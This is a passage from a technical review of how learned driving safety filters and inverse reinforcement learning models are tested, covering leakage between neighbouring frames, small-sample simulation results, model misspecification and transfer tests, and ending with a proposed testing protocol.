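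Direct prediction is a useful reference because it has the same inputs as the filter. Its miss rate was about a seventh of the best filter's, so most of the filter's misses come from restrictions that the filter and its desired control impose, not from unpredictable drivers. Some loss of accuracy may be acceptable in exchange for weights that people can interpret, but a loss this large suggests that the assumed desired control needs work before anyone relies on the weights.

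### Leakage between neighbouring frames

Remy and colleagues do not state whether they split the training and test data by record, by car or by time period. This matters because the drone recordings have ten frames per second. Five minutes contain 3,000 frames, so 30,000 records is about ten per frame, presumably one centred on each car.

If an analyst splits the records at random between training and test data, 96% of the test records will have a neighbouring record in the training data, from the same car a tenth of a second earlier or later. The two records share 29 of their 30 frames of history, and the car's acceleration hardly changes between them. A network can therefore score well by memorising the neighbouring record, without learning anything that applies to another encounter. This is called leakage, meaning that information about the test data reaches the model during training.

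Leakage can distort comparisons between models as well as their scores. A flexible network that predicts controls directly can exploit a memorised neighbouring frame more easily than a filter can, so some of its advantage at the intersection could be due to leakage. The reported uncertainties, about 0.01 metres and 0.3 percentage points, would also be too small if they were calculated as though neighbouring frames were independent.

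*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight* uses a better split. All participants saw the same 40 maps, and the final test used eight that were excluded from training for every model. A random 20% of the training records were used only to decide when to stop training. The study therefore measures how well a model of a person in the training data works on new maps. Testing predictions about new people would require holding out participants as well.

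### The driving tests of additive shares

To test their learned shares, Cosner and colleagues first counted how often recorded actions in the validation data violated the learned constraint, an even-split constraint and the worst-case constraint. They then used each constraint as a safety filter for a simulated car in 120 ten-second scenarios. The car's ordinary controller imitated recorded driving, with an extra acceleration of 1 metre per second squared to make it irresponsible.

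| Result | Worst case | Even split | Learned shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations in validation data | 43.99% | 8.13% | 9.51% |
| Safety violations in simulation | 0.833% | 2.50% | 0.833% |
| Time spent off the road | 1.48% | 0.59% | 0.54% |
| Distance covered | 290.21 | 309.21 | 307.84 |

On the recordings, the even split did slightly better than the learned shares, but in simulation it had three times as many safety violations. Both differences arise because training favours large shares, which tighten the constraint. Recorded drivers violate a tighter constraint more often, so it fits the recordings less well, but a car that obeys it drives more carefully.

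Some violations in the recordings are also unavoidable. If two drivers together break the barrier inequality, at least one of them must break their own part of it, however the shares divide the effort, because the shares cannot add up to less than zero. Cosner and colleagues did not report how many violations were of this kind, which makes the difference between 8.13% and 9.51% harder to interpret.

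The simulation result rests on very few violations. If the percentages count scenarios, there was one violation in 120 scenarios for the worst case, three for the even split and one for the learned shares. If the even split and the learned shares were equally safe, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the learned shares about 31% of the time. The 95% confidence intervals run from 0.02% to 4.6% for one violation and from 0.5% to 7.1% for three. Reliably distinguishing true rates of 0.83% and 2.5% would take about 900 scenarios per method.

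Even a clear difference would not show that the network had learned who is responsible in which situation, because a constant positive share would also make the car more careful than an even split does. Cosner and colleagues could test for this by giving every driver the average of the learned shares. If this constant share performed as well as the learned shares, the benefit would come from general caution.

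The simulation provides better evidence against worst-case assumptions. The car with the worst-case constraint covered about 6% less distance and spent more than twice as much time off the road, presumably because it swerved or braked for dangers the other cars did not create.

Cosner and colleagues also examined two crashes. In one, a car hit another from behind, and the learned shares and constraint violations both indicated that the rear driver was at fault. In the other, a car turned onto a road in front of an approaching driver who kept accelerating. Both drivers violated the constraint, but the approaching driver did so more severely just before the crash. Cosner and colleagues consider that driver "ultimately culpable", though they acknowledge that other interpretations are possible. A proper test would compare the model's output on many crashes with the judgments of investigators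 who had not seen it.

### A wrong model of the two cars

A wrong model can pass a held-out test if the test encounters resemble the training encounters. Car 1's true desired speed is 1 and its true weight is 0.2, but a model with a desired speed of 0.25 and a weight of 0.5 reproduces the recorded speeds exactly at a separation of 2. The table compares this model with the true one at other separations, with everything else known.

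| Separation | True speeds | Speeds under the wrong model | Error for car 1 | Error for car 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 and −0.75 | 0 and −0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | −0.27 and −0.68 | −0.17 and −0.58 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.47 and −0.87 | 0.25 and −1 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 1 and −1 | 0.25 and −1 | 0.75 | 0 |

At separations between 1.9 and 2.1, the wrong model's errors stay below 0.02, so even a thousand held-out encounters in this range would provide little evidence against it. Closer encounters are only slightly more informative. With a noise variance of 0.1, it takes about 30 records at a separation of 1.5 to favour the true model by 20 to 1, whereas a single record at a separation of 5 typically favours the true model by about 17 to 1.

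No constraint is active at a separation of 5, so the wrong desired speed shows up directly in that record. The test should therefore include free driving, even if the analyst leaves it out when fitting the weight.

Testing only on free driving is not enough either. A model with the right desired speed of 1 and a weight of 0.5 predicts the speeds perfectly at a separation of 5, but is wrong by 0.375 for each car at a separation of 2. The analyst needs a separate score for each kind of situation, because an average over mostly free driving would hide this error. If the constraint is active in a tenth of the records, and errors are similar in the rest, cutting the error in that tenth by 30% improves the overall average by only 3%.

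### Good predictions and true parameters

*Inverse Optimization with Noisy Data* (Aswani, Shen and Siddiq, 2015) defines two properties of methods that infer the parameters of an optimisation problem from noisy solutions. A method is risk consistent if, as the amount of data grows, its prediction error approaches the lowest that any parameter value in the model can achieve. It is estimation consistent if its parameter estimate approaches the true value.

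Risk consistency can hold even when the model is wrong, because it refers only to the best prediction the model allows. Estimation consistency requires that the model contain the process that generated the data, and that different parameters predict different actions in situations that actually occur. The noise must also average to zero and be independent of the situation and the true action. A held-out error that falls as the training data grow is evidence of better prediction, but it does not show that the estimated weight is approaching the driver's.

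Aswani and colleagues prove that matching predicted to observed solutions has both properties under their conditions, at least when the inner problem is strictly convex, as the filter is with positive weights. They also prove that two methods based on approximate optimality conditions, one of which uses KKT residuals, have neither in general. These methods measure how far a recorded action is from being optimal, but noise moves the action itself. This mismatch biases the estimate, as in the earlier stationarity estimate of 0.234 for a true weight of 0.2. The choice of error measure therefore matters even with plenty of data.

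Real drivers do not satisfy these conditions exactly, so it is important to know how much a slightly wrong model matters. Skalse and Abate (2022) study this for rewards in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They call a behavioural model robust to a particular mistake if an analyst who uses the model infers a reward equivalent to the true one despite that mistake. Their main results use two definitions of equivalence. One requires that the two rewards make the same policies optimal, and the other requires that they rank all policies in the same order.

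A model that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour is not robust to any mistake. The Boltzmann-rational model, in which an agent chooses better actions with exponentially higher probability, is more robust because it still identifies the optimal policies if the real agent takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often. But none of the standard models is robust to a wrong assumption about the dynamics or about how strongly the agent discounts the future.

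These results require exact equivalence, so even a tiny error in the reward counts as a failure. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) instead measures the distance between the inferred and the true reward, and finds that very mild misspecification can still lead to very large errors.

They prove their theorems for reward functions much more flexible than a filter with one or two unknown numbers, and they note that restricting the rewards can remove some of the failures. But the filter has a similar weakness when drivers barely have to adjust their speeds. Suppose each car gives up only 0.05, so the true weight is 0.5. If the analyst's guess for car 1's desired speed is 0.05 too high, the inferred weight is 0.33, and if it is 0.05 too low, the weight is 1. Both models reproduce the recorded speeds. The same mistake matters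 less when the cars give up more. In the original example, where car 1 gave up 1, it would change the weight by only about 0.01.

### Testing whether an estimate transfers

If the learned preference is real, it should still predict the cars' speeds when something else changes. Suppose car 2 meets the same driver at the same separation of 2, but its desired speed is −2 instead of −1. The true model predicts speeds of −0.8 for car 1 and −1.55 for car 2, so car 1 backs up. The wrong model, with its desired speed of 0.25 and weight of 0.5, predicts −0.5 and −1.25. It had no error at this separation when car 2's desired speed was −1, but now it is wrong by 0.3 for each car.

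*Understanding electricity consumption behaviour through Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar test on real behaviour. The method learns a reward from a household's consumption, freezes it, and trains a new policy under that reward on two-week periods before and after the training data. It then compares the new policy's behaviour with the household's. Freezing the reward and training a new policy shows how well the reward generalises, separately from the original policy. The periods are close to the training data so that habits are unlikely to have changed, which also makes the test rather easy.

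The corresponding test for a safety filter holds the learned weight or margin fixed and changes the desired control, the road or the vehicle. There is no general guarantee that the learned value will transfer. Skalse and Abate show that, under the standard models of behaviour, an inferred reward is not guaranteed to have the right optimal policies when the dynamics change arbitrarily. More varied training data can help. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, reports a proof that a reward can transfer without being fully identified if the training environments differ enough for their transition matrices to be linearly independent.

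In simulations, researchers can check a learned reward or constraint against the true one. *Hybrid-AIRL* (2025) identifies the lack of direct validation as a limitation of earlier work on inferred rewards. It trains new agents on the learned reward alone and measures how well they do under the true reward. It warns against relying on this test for poker, because the agents train against a random opponent, which even a player who always raises can beat. Traffic that moves at constant speed is similarly easy for a driving agent to handle.

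*IR³* (2026), which reconstructs the rewards that language models were trained on, notes that a reconstructed reward can match the original on average but differ where it most influences training. It therefore tests the reconstruction by training new models on it. These models recovered 96–99% of the original improvement, which is stronger evidence of an accurate reconstruction than a high correlation between the two rewards.

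Zhang and colleagues used both kinds of check in their 2026 work on learned constraints. In four simulated mazes, they measured the overlap between the learned and true forbidden regions, defined as the area the two share divided by the area that either covers. The average overlap was 0.71 for their method and 0.43 for ICSDICE. For this comparison, they marked the 15% of positions with the highest scores as forbidden. Because this fixed the size of the learned region in advance, the overlap tests only its location and shape, not whether the method could learn a personal margin, which affects the region's size.

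They also planned routes with each learned constraint. In one maze, an imitation method without an explicit constraint broke the true constraint in only 0.1% of time steps, but reached the goal from just 5 of 20 starting points. A planner that knew the true constraint reached the goal from 19, but broke the constraint in 3.2% of time steps because the controller cut corners. The imitation method would look safer if judged by violations alone, so violation rates should be reported with a measure of progress. The result with the true constraint also shows which errors come from the planner.

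### A testing protocol

These difficulties suggest the following procedure for a learned safety preference:

1. Keep whole encounters together when splitting the data. To make claims about new drivers or new places, keep all records of some drivers or places out of the training data too.
2. Score conflicts and free driving separately, and include separations and speeds that differ from those in the training data.
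3. Compare the fitted filter with a constant-speed forecast, the desired control alone, an even split and the best single weight. A network that predicts the controls directly shows how much accuracy the filter gives up.
4. Freeze the preference and test it where the desired control or the vehicle is different, using measurements of the new desired control that do not come from the conflicts being predicted.
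5. Refit the model from several starting points and with slightly different desired controls. If the held-out error stays the same while the weight changes, the data do not determine the weight.
6. Compute confidence intervals by resampling encounters or drivers, not individual frames.

For step 5, an analyst with only a few unknown parameters can also search a grid of values. Aswani and colleagues propose an enumeration method for up to four or five parameters. It avoids the risk that gradient descent stops at a poor solution. Tests on artificial data are still useful if the analyst generates the data with a different model from the one being fitted, such as one in which drivers react late.

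An analyst could carry out most of these steps with the lane-swap recordings that Remy and colleagues used in 2024. The recordings cover 19 pairs of drivers, so the analyst could fit the model 19 times, leaving out a different pair each time, and compare the model's error on that pair with the unweighted filter's error. The recordings contain little free driving, so each participant would also have to change lanes alone a few times. The 1,105 trials come to about 58 per pair, and trials by the same pair resemble one another. If the correlation between them were 0.2, the trials would contain about as much information as 90 independent ones, and confidence intervals that account for this correlation would be three and a half times as wide as intervals calculated as if every trial were independent.
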